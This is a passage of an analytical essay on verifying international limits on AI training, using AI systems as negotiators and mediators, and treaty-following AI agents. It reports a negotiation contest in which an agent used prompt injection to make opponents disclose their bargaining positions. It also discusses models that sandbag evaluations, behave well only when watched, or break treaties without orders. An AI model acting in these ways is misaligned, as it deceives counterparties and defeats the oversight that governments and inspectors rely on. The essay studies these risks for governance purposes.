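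AI could help by searching satellite images for data centres. Cooling towers on a small building are a fairly clear sign of a 10 MW data centre, which may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. At 1 MW this sign disappears. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the 10 MW detection limit rests on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A state that deliberately hides its sites may also be able to conceal larger ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

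Better image recognition alone would not solve this. Suppose ten hidden 1 MW sites lie among 100,000 ordinary buildings with similar chillers, and an AI system flags 90% of the hidden sites and 1% of the ordinary buildings. Inspectors then have a list of about 1,009 buildings, of which 9 are real sites. If a second system checks those buildings against electricity bills, building permits and customs records, with the same error rates and with errors independent of the first system's, the list shrinks to about 8 real sites and 10 false alarms. Comparing records at this scale is slow for people and well suited to AI, but it depends on a utility or customs office keeping honest records and sharing them. Inspectors still have to visit the roughly 18 remaining buildings, and the host government has to let them in.

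### Showing what the chips are doing

Training a model and running a finished one both consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. In Scher and Thiergart's general method, the operator logs every job, inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can, and the operator shows that the chip time they cannot confirm is too short for a forbidden run.

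That leaves little room for error. A country with a million H100s could break the 10²⁵ cap with 1% of its chip time in one month, so if 5% of that month's chip time is unconfirmed, the unconfirmed time could hide five such runs. Some of it has an innocent explanation. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a job that needs 10²⁵ operations may perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. But an operator could also claim to be repeating calculations while doing something else.

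Spot checks can catch a cheat even when only a small part of the log is false. A data centre that both sides trust can re-run a short piece of a logged job and compare the results. Suppose 1% of the logged chip time is false, and each check picks chip time at random and always exposes a false entry if it lands on one. Then 41 checks give a one-in-three chance of catching the cheat, which was enough for deterrence in the two-developer race, and about 230 checks give a 90% chance. Building a facility that both sides trust not to leak their code is hard, and Scher and Thiergart allowed one to five years for it. Re-runs would miss a cheat who logged a real job but overstated how much computing it took, because the results would still match.

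Limiting communication between chips requires no access to code. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of intermediate data, while chips that answer questions in text need to send little more than words. Scher and Thiergart would arrange chips in pods of 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. In their example, each pod can send a million bits a second. A cheat who splits a large model across 128 pods must pass on about 5,000 16-bit numbers, or 80,000 bits, for every token, so the whole system processes 12.5 tokens a second. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model at about 2.6 million tokens a second. Even if the cheat compresses the data a hundredfold, training is still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

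This is probably the best available check on a training cap. Scher and Thiergart estimate in one part of their report that it needs less than a year, and in another that it needs less than two. Inspectors, with the help of cameras, would have to make sure nobody connects a second cable. The limit might also stop chips from generating images or video. It would be less effective if future training consisted mostly of models generating their own practice material, because that resembles ordinary use.

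Power and network readings are easier to collect but also easier to fake. Ansari reports that classifiers can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to evade them. In a hypothetical example from Scher and Thiergart, training keeps chips 40% busy and ordinary use keeps them 20% busy. A cheat could slow training until it looked like ordinary use, and the training would take only twice as long. They suggest letting inspectors read the code briefly while recording the chips' normal power and network patterns, then read it again only if those patterns change.

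AI could add the most at this stage. An AI system inside a sealed environment could read the code for every job instead of a sample, compare the logs with power and network readings, and look for jobs whose claimed computing exceeds what they need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists two related unsolved problems: detecting code designed to fool a re-run, and predicting how much power an honestly reported job should draw. AI systems can work on both, but they would still depend on meters that someone has installed and guarded.

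### Building the check into the hardware

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a device on or beside a chip that records or restricts what the chip does. One design puts a small secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory to compare with the log, block communication with unapproved chips, or prevent the chip from running without a current licence. If such devices were secure enough, inspectors would not need to know where every chip was.

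The extra circuitry need not take up much space. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 security blocks per chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. That comes to at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but engineers built these for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. It is harder to build a counter that a government cannot secretly alter while it has the chip. Ansari doesn't require hardware that nobody can break and would accept tamper-evident hardware, which shows signs of interference and meets a standard similar to the one nuclear inspectors use.

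Prototypes exist, but they are small. In mid-2026 the hardware firm Amodo reported in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it was building a pilot system for re-running jobs on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes. These tests are useful, but a treaty would cover thousands of chips, far more than a rack holds.

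### Checking the finished model

Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, so the parties may also want to test models trained below the cap. The inspecting side first needs to know that it is testing the right model, not a weaker substitute. Attestation could confirm this by comparing a fingerprint of the model taken during the test with one taken while the model is in use. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take one to four years, mainly because existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-equipped state.

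It is harder to know whether the test measures what matters. A developer may have trained the model to do badly on dangerous tasks, the model may underperform for reasons of its own, or the testers may miss a technique that would make the model much more capable. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides could build an "evaluations bot" that examines the model directly and retrains it to bring out hidden abilities. The bot could run far more experiments than a visiting team, and neither side would have to let the other's scientists handle the model. But people would still have to decide which abilities count as dangerous and how much evidence is enough. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, updated in March 2026, reports that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

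Intelligence agencies may notice if a country starts using a model much more capable than any it has declared. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be easier when the model has visible economic or military uses than when a government uses it only for AI research or hacking.

### Why the cap has to keep falling

More efficient algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a cap has to fall tenfold (one row of the table above) roughly every two years to keep blocking the same model. If inspectors initially have to find sites with 10,000 chips, they would have to find single containers about four years later. A treaty that restricts research might slow this pace, and AI systems that do research might speed it up.

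Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a lower cap affects some parts of verification much more than others. If every known chip is under supervision, a lower cap makes the work more expensive but not impossible, whereas finding hidden chips becomes much harder. This is a strong reason to register chips early, because a chip that inspectors register while the cap is 10²⁵ will still be on their list when the cap is 10²³.

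A cheat could also scatter training, for example by splitting 100,000 chips into 20 sites of 5,000, each using about 6 MW. Scher and Thiergart think a state might accept a cost penalty of about 30% for doing so. But if all 20 sites are secret, the cheat has to hide every one. If each site has a 2% chance of discovery and the chances are independent, inspectors have a 33% chance of finding at least one. At 10% per site, the chance rises to 88%. Splitting up a secret project therefore helps only if the smaller sites are much harder to find than one large site.

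Spreading computation across small sites is more useful to a cheat if those sites are legal and exempt from monitoring. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would therefore monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. It would also limit further training of existing models, which a cap on initial training would not cover, to 10²³ operations. Rules this strict would bring universities and small companies under supervision as well as the leading developers.

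### Access now or new hardware first

Researchers agree that a training cap could eventually be verified, but they disagree about whether verification could start with today's technology. Scher and Thiergart think it probably could, if governments were willing to open their data centres. They acknowledge that most of the technical methods need years of work, but argue that inspectors can often do the same job. For example, a government that cannot rely on a secure chip can send someone to examine the chip or read its code.

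*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) is less optimistic about the present. It judges that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort, including installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides trust. These conclusions rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that training scattered across many sites works with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

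The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024. Each estimate counts time from when somebody funds the work, so the two years since November 2024 do not necessarily reduce the time remaining.

| Method | Time needed | What the inspected side must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical counts | Under 1 year | Visits and cameras |
| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Under 1 year | Protected contact with staff |
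| Limits on connections between chips | Under 1 or 2 years | Visits, cameras and new network equipment |
| Power and network patterns | Under 2 years | Sensors and brief access to code |
| AI review of secret data | 1–4 years | Data supplied to a sealed system |
| Fingerprinting a tested model | 1–4 years | Trusted hardware for testing and use |
| Re-running logged jobs | 1–5 years | Code and data sent to a trusted site |
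| Hardware-enabled guarantees | 2–5 years | New devices on or beside the chips |

Much of the disagreement is about what governments will tolerate. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, while Harack and colleagues assume that the most sensitive data centres will have secrets to protect. Scher and Thiergart have the better case for a simple training cap, because it relies mostly on counts, cameras and connection limits, which reveal little about a country's models. Harack and colleagues' caution is more persuasive for rules about what a model may do, because checking those rules requires access to the model or its code. Scher and Thiergart also recommend keeping AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspectors can enter the data centres without seeing the bases.

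Baker and colleagues take a position between the two. They propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider the last three the most readily available, and expect that violators could evade the three technical layers until research advances substantially. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 13% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 34% chance. This calculation again assumes independence, which is doubtful because a small, loyal and well-guarded team could defeat all three at once.

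A joint US-Chinese paper of 24 November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), also favours combining methods. It divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches and describes them as complementary. Judging by the names, the first would include inspections and interviews, the second re-running jobs, and the third controls built into chips or networks. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and consultation with governments and industry.

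AI could shorten the wait by helping to design verification hardware and search it for flaws, but it would speed up some stages much more than others. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. If AI cut the development time by three-quarters, the total would still be about 4.4 to 5 years, because factories have to make the new chips and owners have to replace the old ones. Devices added to existing chips avoid most of that delay. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version that reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and about a year to produce and install. The same cut in development time would reduce the total to 15 to 18 months, provided inspectors already knew where the existing chips were and could get to them.

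## AI as negotiator and mediator

Before inspectors can check a limit on training, governments have to agree on one, and each has a reason to hide how much it would accept. In the 1963 dispute over nuclear inspections, a go-between that knew both governments' real limits could have told them whether some number between three and seven would do. Forethought sketches how AI systems might do this job. An AI delegate would act for each side, its principal, and an AI mediator would work between them:

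1. Each delegate reads its principal's documents and asks about anything they leave unclear.
2. It works out a bargaining strategy, and goes back to the principal when something important comes up that it can't answer with confidence.
3. The mediator hears each side, through its delegate or directly, and keeps what it hears in confidence.
4. It searches for packages of terms that every side would think well of, and proposes one.
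5. Each delegate takes the proposal to its principal, and explains the trade-offs and how hard it would be to get more.

Machines have their clearest advantage in the fourth step. A treaty with ten open questions and five possible answers to each has nearly ten million (5¹⁰) packages, and negotiators who settle the questions one at a time never consider most of them.

A mediator can look for trades in which each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, which negotiation researchers call log-rolling. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had people argue about a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong one and wants a refund, the seller refuses, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Each side divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it values them. The buyer put 57 points on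 a refund and 14 on keeping its review up, while the average seller put 39 on refusing the refund and 30 on getting that review taken down. If the seller pays nothing and the review stays, the buyer gets 14 points from these two issues and the seller gets 39. If the seller pays half and the buyer removes the review, both do better, with about 29 points for the buyer and 50 for the seller.

### Advising, bargaining and mediating

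An AI system can do three jobs in a negotiation. An adviser suggests moves to one side and leaves the decisions to a person. A delegate makes the moves itself. A mediator works for all sides at once. Alignment is enough for the first two, since a government needs to trust only its own adviser or delegate. A mediator also needs a neutral operator, unless the sides run it together. If the mediator and both delegates are copies of one company's model, a blind spot in that model affects every party.

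*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI adviser, coach and delegate as ways of helping one side in a negotiation. In the study, 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with a different kind of help in each game. They preferred the adviser but gained most with the delegate.

Governments would probably share the players' preference, and they would have better reason to. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent bought one for $900. Forethought's design avoids this particular accident because the delegate brings back a proposal and the principal decides whether to accept it.

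Making sure that the delegate has understood what its principal wants is harder. Hale and Gratch asked people to state their priorities again after the jersey dispute, and the correlation with their earlier answers was only moderate (0.58). Even a delegate that had recorded the earlier answers perfectly would have bargained for some things its principal no longer cared much about. Governments also have ministries that disagree about priorities. Forethought adds that a delegate may learn to please its principal in the short term at the expense of the principal's real interests, and considers this problem unsolved.

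### Why parties shade the truth

Even with perfect delegates, a mediator can find the best package only if the parties tell it the truth, and they often get a better deal by misleading it slightly. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure fully removes this problem in a simple sale.

In their main example, a seller owns an object that a buyer may want. The seller's value *s* and the buyer's value *b* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own. A sale is worthwhile whenever *b* is greater than *s*. Both name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Rational players can end up with the seller asking for ⅔*s* + ¼ and the buyer offering ⅔*b* + 1/12, in which case they trade only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least ¼. For example, a seller with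 a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a sale that would have been worth 0.2 to them jointly.

Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out a better procedure with an argument called the revelation principle. For any procedure, however elaborate, a mediator could ask both parties for their true values and then play the strategies that rational parties with those values would use. Neither party would gain by lying to the mediator, because if a lie helped, a different strategy would have helped in the original procedure. So it is enough to study mediators to whom the parties have no reason to lie.

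Such a mediator has to let a keen buyer keep as much as it could have gained by posing as a reluctant one, and has to do the same for the seller. If nobody outside contributes money, and either party can refuse to take part when it expects to lose, the rule for when to trade has to satisfy

E[(*b* − *s* − ½) × *p*(*s*, *b*)] ≥ 0

where *p*(*s*, *b*) is the probability of a sale and E is the average over all possible values. Put another way, the gap between the two values has to average at least 1/2 among the sales that take place. If every worthwhile sale took place, the gap would average only 1/3. The mediator therefore has to turn down sales with small gaps, and the average reaches 1/2 when it refuses every sale with a gap below 1/4. That is the same cut-off as in the midpoint procedure, which turns out to be as good as any procedure can be.

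If every worthwhile sale took place, the expected gain would be 1/6. The best mechanism achieves 9/64, which is 27/32 of that, or about 84%. It blocks 44% of worthwhile sales, but these are small deals, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

In the same example, a fixed price of 1/2 captures 75% of the gains without either side reporting anything. The best possible mediator would therefore add only nine percentage points. Fixed prices do worse in some other cases, but McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that they can capture at least half the gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

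A more intelligent mediator would face the same 84% limit, because the limit comes from the parties' incentives, not from difficulty in reasoning about their reports. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes benefit from lying to the mediator, but hopes for a design in which this is rare, or in which the parties find it hard to tell when lying would benefit them. The second hope looks weak if each party has a capable delegate, since the delegate would be good at working out when to bluff.

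### Ways around the limit

Verifying one side's private facts would be enough to remove the problem. If an AI inspector could confirm what the good is worth to the seller, the mediator could set the price at that value, and the buyer would buy whenever the sale was worthwhile. The seller would then gain nothing from the sale, so it would want something else in return for letting the inspector examine its records. An inspector may be able to count a government's chips, but it has no record showing how much the government would give up to avoid a race.

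An outside subsidy can help too, but in the uniform example it must be at least 1/6, which equals the average gain from making every worthwhile sale. The paper *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many results showing that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but these results are of little use in a negotiation between two superpowers.

Initial ownership also matters. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, found that partners with private values can divide an asset without loss, provided none begins with too large a share. Two governments might therefore find it easier to settle who gets a data centre they built and own together than one that belongs to only one of them.

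The theorem also applies only when the parties are unsure that a deal is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the seller's value is below 0.4 and the buyer's is above 0.6, a price of 0.5 always works. A mediator therefore has the most trouble with agreements of doubtful value. Governments that disagree about the danger of AI may see a pause in its development as such an agreement.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's result about brokers deserves more attention from anyone planning to buy mediation from an AI company. Suppose a buyer and a seller can trade only through a broker who maximises its own profit, and their valuations are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The broker allows a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. Half of the possible gains from trade are lost, the broker keeps a quarter, and the buyer and seller share the remaining quarter.

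### What a mediator gains by keeping secrets

A territorial dispute differs from a sale because what each side keeps secret, its own strength, also determines what the other would get by fighting. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows how a mediator with no money, army or information of its own can still prevent some wars in this situation by controlling what each side learns about the other.

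Suppose two states dispute a prize of 100, and a war would destroy 30 of it. Each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the state itself knows which. Two equally strong states would get 35 each from a war, while a strong state would take all 70 from a weak one. A strong state won't accept half the prize, because it expects to get (35 + 70)/2 = 52.5 from fighting a rival of unknown strength.

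The mediator asks each state in private whether it is strong, and then follows a rule that both know in advance:

| What the states report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong state with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, otherwise quits, and war follows |

A strong state that receives a 50–50 proposal can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak. If everyone has reported honestly, the chance that the rival is strong is 4/7. Fighting is then worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, so the strong state has nothing to gain by refusing. If it knew that the rival was weak, it would fight, because fighting would then be worth 70.

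The threat to quit keeps weak states from lying about their strength. A weak state that claims to be strong gets better terms from a weak rival but risks a war with a strong one, in which it would get nothing. On average, it receives 43.75 whether it lies or not.

War breaks out only when both states are strong and the mediator quits, which happens 12.5% of the time. If the proposals always revealed what the rival had reported, the best rule would lead to war 20% of the time, so secrecy prevents more than a third of those wars. Hörner and colleagues also proved that this kind of mediator, who can only make recommendations, prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. This is encouraging for disputes between governments, because no court can force them to settle.

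Hörner and colleagues think mediation may be no better than direct talks unless the mediator can commit to walking away from two strong states, even when both would have accepted an even split. An AI mediator might have an advantage because attestation could show both sides that it is running the agreed rule, whereas a human envoy whose reputation depends on reaching a deal is under pressure to keep talking. Governments would still have to approve an AI instructed to let some wars happen. Secrecy also helps less when states are hiding something other than their strength. Hörner and colleagues note that separate private meetings brought no advantage in a similar model where each side hid its own cost of war.

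Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the rule in the table on students, with a computer as the mediator and its rule displayed on a screen. Weak players admitted their weakness to the computer 57% of the time, compared with 31% when they sent messages directly to their opponent. But the mediator did not make peace more common. Players avoided conflict in 55% of rounds with the mediator and 57% without it, both below the 87.5% that the theory predicted.

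Some of the trouble came from weak players who still lied, which made the computer quit more often. The rest came from strong players who reported honestly but then rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals they received. These rejections were reasonable. When everyone is honest, accepting half and fighting are both worth exactly 50 to a strong player, so if even a few players lie, a strong player does better by fighting.

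If AI delegates play this game better than students, they might fight more. Casella and colleagues' analysis implies that, with as much lying as they observed, strong players should have rejected every 50–50 proposal. The students accepted nearly 60% of them, and some of the peace depended on this leniency. A sensible designer might give up some secrecy and use the rule with a 20% risk of war, which doesn't collapse when a few parties lie.

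### How well AI mediators have done

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of an AI mediator, which involved no bargaining. The researchers trained a system they called the Habermas Machine to write statements that people with different opinions could endorse. Each member of a small group wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many candidate statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a ranked-choice count picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement and the system revised it. The whole process took about 15 minutes.

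The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators by a modest margin, 56% to 44%, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Perhaps more important, group members disagreed less after a discussion with the AI mediator, but not after one without a mediator.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay on the system, reports that the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements people liked. Treaty mediators could borrow this method and try thousands of packages on a model of each delegation before showing anyone a draft. The essay warns that the predictions may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, which would be a serious fault in a mediator between Washington and Beijing. Endorsing a paragraph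 about the voting age also costs nothing, so participants had little reason to hide what they thought. (A mediator that chooses the wording can steer a group as well as reconcile it.)

The jersey dispute is closer to a real quarrel. Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people to play the seller, against an AI buyer, and 50 to act as mediators. Some disputes had a human mediator, some had one built on GPT-5, and some had none. The AI mediator was significantly better than the human ones at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trade-offs. It may also have helped people reach better joint outcomes when their priorities left more room for a trade, but this result was only marginally significant.

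The human mediators were novices from a crowdsourcing site, so the comparison provides little evidence about professionals. Both kinds of mediator could also see each side's stated priorities, so the comparison leaves out the problem of getting people to reveal them. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) addresses more of that problem with a system that interviews both sides privately before they meet. Its test case was a conflict between roommates.

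### How well AI delegates have done

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran the largest contest between AI negotiators. The 253 entrants wrote instructions for agents that all used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, puts the total in the published version at more than 180,000.

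Agents instructed to be friendly and sympathetic reached more deals than colder agents, but took a smaller share when they reached one. Agents instructed to be domineering took a larger share. The overall winner prepared before making any offers by working through its own priorities, the other side's likely priorities and the point at which it should walk away. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked in the 99th percentile for total value created and the 93rd for value kept.

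The agent that kept the most value in the contest used prompt injection: it put commands in its messages that its opponents mistook for instructions, which made them reveal their bargaining positions. A human diplomat would ignore such a message, but an AI delegate that knows the least its government would accept might reveal it. Forethought considers the security required for high-stakes negotiation out of reach today, and this contest shows one reason why. The injecting agent also left one of the worst impressions on its opponents, which would matter to governments that have to negotiate with each other again.

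Every agent in that contest ran on the same model, so it compared instructions rather than AI with people. *PieArena* (2026) compared AI with people, using business-school cases, 167 human sessions and more than 25,000 negotiations between AI agents, and found that leading models negotiated at the level of MBA students. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that people and language models did about equally well overall in bargaining games with several players. Specialised agents that calculated probabilities gained the most by making aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected. So a lack of ordinary bargaining skill is probably no longer what holds AI delegates back.

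The experiment most like Forethought's design, though without a mediator, is Anthropic's *Project Deal*. In December 2025 the company's Claude model interviewed employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards the employees exchanged the actual goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Many said they would pay for such a service. The average deal was worth about $22, between colleagues who could inspect the goods and complain in the corridor. (Anthropic and others have also studied what happens when one side has the stronger agent.)

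Work on diplomacy itself is at an earlier stage. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* reports on the launch of MOVE 37, a Belfer Center project that aims to design and prototype AI tools for negotiators. At the launch, the organisers were still asking what to research first. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, looked at how AI could support working mediators. They warn that people's values shift during a dispute and that some parties act in bad faith, which makes it hard to decide whose wishes the system should put first.

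The experiments therefore support a fairly narrow optimism. AI systems can draft acceptable wording, calm an argument, spot trades and bargain competently. But no participant in the experiments could attack the other side, hide an army from the mediator or secretly break the deal a year later.

### When there is no deal to find

Better negotiators can't help if no deal would benefit both sides. Suppose the leading AI developer would lose 10 from a pause in training and its rival would gain 6. The leader won't accept less than 10 for pausing and the rival won't pay more than 6, so the bargaining range is empty and no mediator can get them to agree.

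Side payments or links to other issues can create a bargaining range where none seemed to exist, when one side gains more from a concession than the other loses by making it. Suppose a pause would leave the leader 4 worse off and the rival 7 better off. The leader would refuse to pause for nothing but would accept a payment of 5. Alternatively, the rival could open its data centres to inspectors, which would leave it 3 worse off and the leader 6 better off. Neither side would make its concession alone, but exchanging the two would leave the leader 2 better off and the rival 4 better off. A mediator that can search across arms control, trade and chip exports will find more of these swaps than separate teams of specialists would.

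Linking the pause to another deal is much less convincing in the first case, where the pause hurts the leader more than it helps the rival. Suppose the two sides could also sign a trade agreement worth 12 to each. Trade and pause together would give the leader 2 and the rival 18, so both would prefer the package to nothing. But trade alone would give them a total of 24 instead of 20, which they could divide so that both did better than with the package. The leader would accept the pause only if it believed that the rival would otherwise refuse to trade, which makes the link closer to a threat than to a discovery by the mediator.

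Other countries could make a deal possible by adding to the rival's offer. If they would also be safer during a pause, and together offered the leader 5, the rival's 6 would bring the total to 11, enough to cover the leader's loss of 10. This seems plausible for AI, because countries that build no leading models would still suffer from a disaster. But they would also face a free-rider problem, since each would prefer that the others pay.

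Linking issues may also help with the honesty problem. In the jersey dispute each side had only 100 points, so a seller who exaggerated the importance of the refund had to understate something else. A mediator handling dozens of issues could impose a similar budget on governments. The budget would not expose a party that cares little about any of the issues but pretends to care a great deal about all of them. Economists are still working on much smaller versions of the problem. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two parties and two assets, which they describe as a minimal step beyond Myerson and Satterthwaite. Adding issues also brings in more ministries and lobbies, any of which may be able to block the whole package.

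A mediator can't remove some obstacles to agreement. Two developers who both think a disaster unlikely may keep racing until their beliefs change. Some leaders don't want a deal on any terms. And where a surprise attack would give one side an advantage, a mediator can propose how to divide what is in dispute but can't make either side keep to it.

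## Using AI agents to make promises binding

Suppose the leading AI power offers a rival a tenth of its future income from AI in exchange for staying out of the race. Both would gain, and the leader may fully intend to keep its promise. But the rival has to give up its programme now, and the payments come later, when the leader may be too strong for anyone to force it to pay. This is Fearon's commitment problem. The rival needs a credible commitment, which is a promise it can rely on because the leader either can't break it or would lose too much by doing so.

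AI agents could easily weaken such promises. A government that breaks a treaty today must rely on officials and soldiers, some of whom object, leak or worry about prosecution. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) warns of AI "henchmen" that are loyal to their government and indifferent to the law. It cites experiments in which machines went along with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. A henchman might also break a treaty without orders because this helps its government. Outsiders could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith.

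One proposal is an AI agent that follows its government's orders except when an order would breach a particular treaty. If such agents did most of a government's work, a leader who wanted to break the treaty would first have to retrain or replace them. The slower and more visible that process is, the more binding the promise would be. If a government can secretly swap its agents over a weekend, the treaty is little more binding than it would be with a signature alone.

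### How a treaty-following agent would work

A treaty between states binds the agent, in a form that the agent can read while it works. Agents can handle very long documents, so negotiators could write separate rules for individual data centres or undersea cables, or rules that take effect only if a certain technology appears. But a longer treaty is harder to agree on and has more room for contradictions. The parties must also decide whose agents the treaty covers. If it covers only the defence ministry's agents, a government can give the forbidden job to another ministry.

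Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent would go through these steps:

1. It looks for possible conflicts between the plan and the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text leaves doubt, it consults other international law, or the rulings of an arbitration body named in the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach.
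5. It refuses if that likelihood exceeds the legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept, and it may suggest a lawful alternative.

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations, and a ministry orders two runs of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each, with the second continuing from the first. If the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that arbitrators would count them as one run, it refuses if its limit on the risk of a breach is 10% and proceeds if the limit is 50%. A strict limit blocks some lawful work, but a loose one encourages governments to erode the treaty through borderline orders. Even under a 10% limit, a government that issues 20 orders, each with a 10% risk of a breach, has an 88% chance of at least one breach if the risks are independent.

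A full legal analysis before every action would be too expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could rely on quick judgement in ordinary cases, as law-abiding people do, and reuse other agents' past reasoning about similar questions.

The agent that first interprets the treaty belongs to one of the parties. AI models tend to tell their users what they want to hear, so a government's agent may favour readings that suit the government. Two honest agents could also disagree, for instance if they use versions of the treaty in different languages. Maas and Olasunkanmi would have independent human experts make the final decision on what the treaty means.

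Agents' legal skill is probably a smaller obstacle than their honesty about how they reason. AI-written submissions to a leading international-law competition in 2025 earned average to superior scores, though judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. In another experiment, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the right method for identifying customary international law, and give plausible answers, without having used that method. The parties could ignore the agents' explanations and test the agents on many cases until both sides accept the answers. People judge human judges in much the same way, by their consistency. Such testing seems reasonable for routine orders but is less reassuring for rare, drastic ones, which are hard to rehearse and are the main reason for having the treaty.

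The other side also has to know that the agent it tested is the one running. Publishing the agent's instructions doesn't prove this. Attestation could match each running agent to the tested version, but a government might secretly run other agents, so inspectors would still have to account for its chips. An agent might also recognise a test and follow the treaty only when it is being watched. And anyone who holds a model's trained parameters needs little compute to undo the training that makes it refuse, so the checks would have to continue for as long as the agent is in use.

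Maas and Olasunkanmi leave the rules for withdrawal open. A notice period is the obvious compromise between letting a state leave as soon as it is strong enough to profit from leaving and holding it forever to a treaty that may no longer make sense. Until the period ended, the agents would keep following the treaty and would refuse orders to prepare a breach, such as an order to train their own replacements. The period would have to be long enough for the other side to rebuild whatever it gave up.

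Suspending a promise is trickier. States often want to stop complying once the other side has cheated, so an agent might need to judge whether cheating has occurred. Its own government would then have a reason to feed it false evidence.

### How a leading state could show restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) start from a harder case, in which the United States seems likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. Rivals might attack first because they fear the United States would "trample" them, meaning use the advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is certain or even likely, but rivals' fear of it could be enough to start a war.

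A promise of restraint faces two difficulties here. The reward for breaking it grows with American power, and the people in charge, or their aims, may change. Patell and Guest use a simple model to show which promises could survive the growth in power. Let *V* be what an aggressive government would gain by trampling its rival, and let *m* be a cost attached to the promise. If the government pays *m* only when it breaks its word, trampling is worth *V* − *m* and restraint is worth 0, so it keeps the promise when

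*m* ≥ *V*

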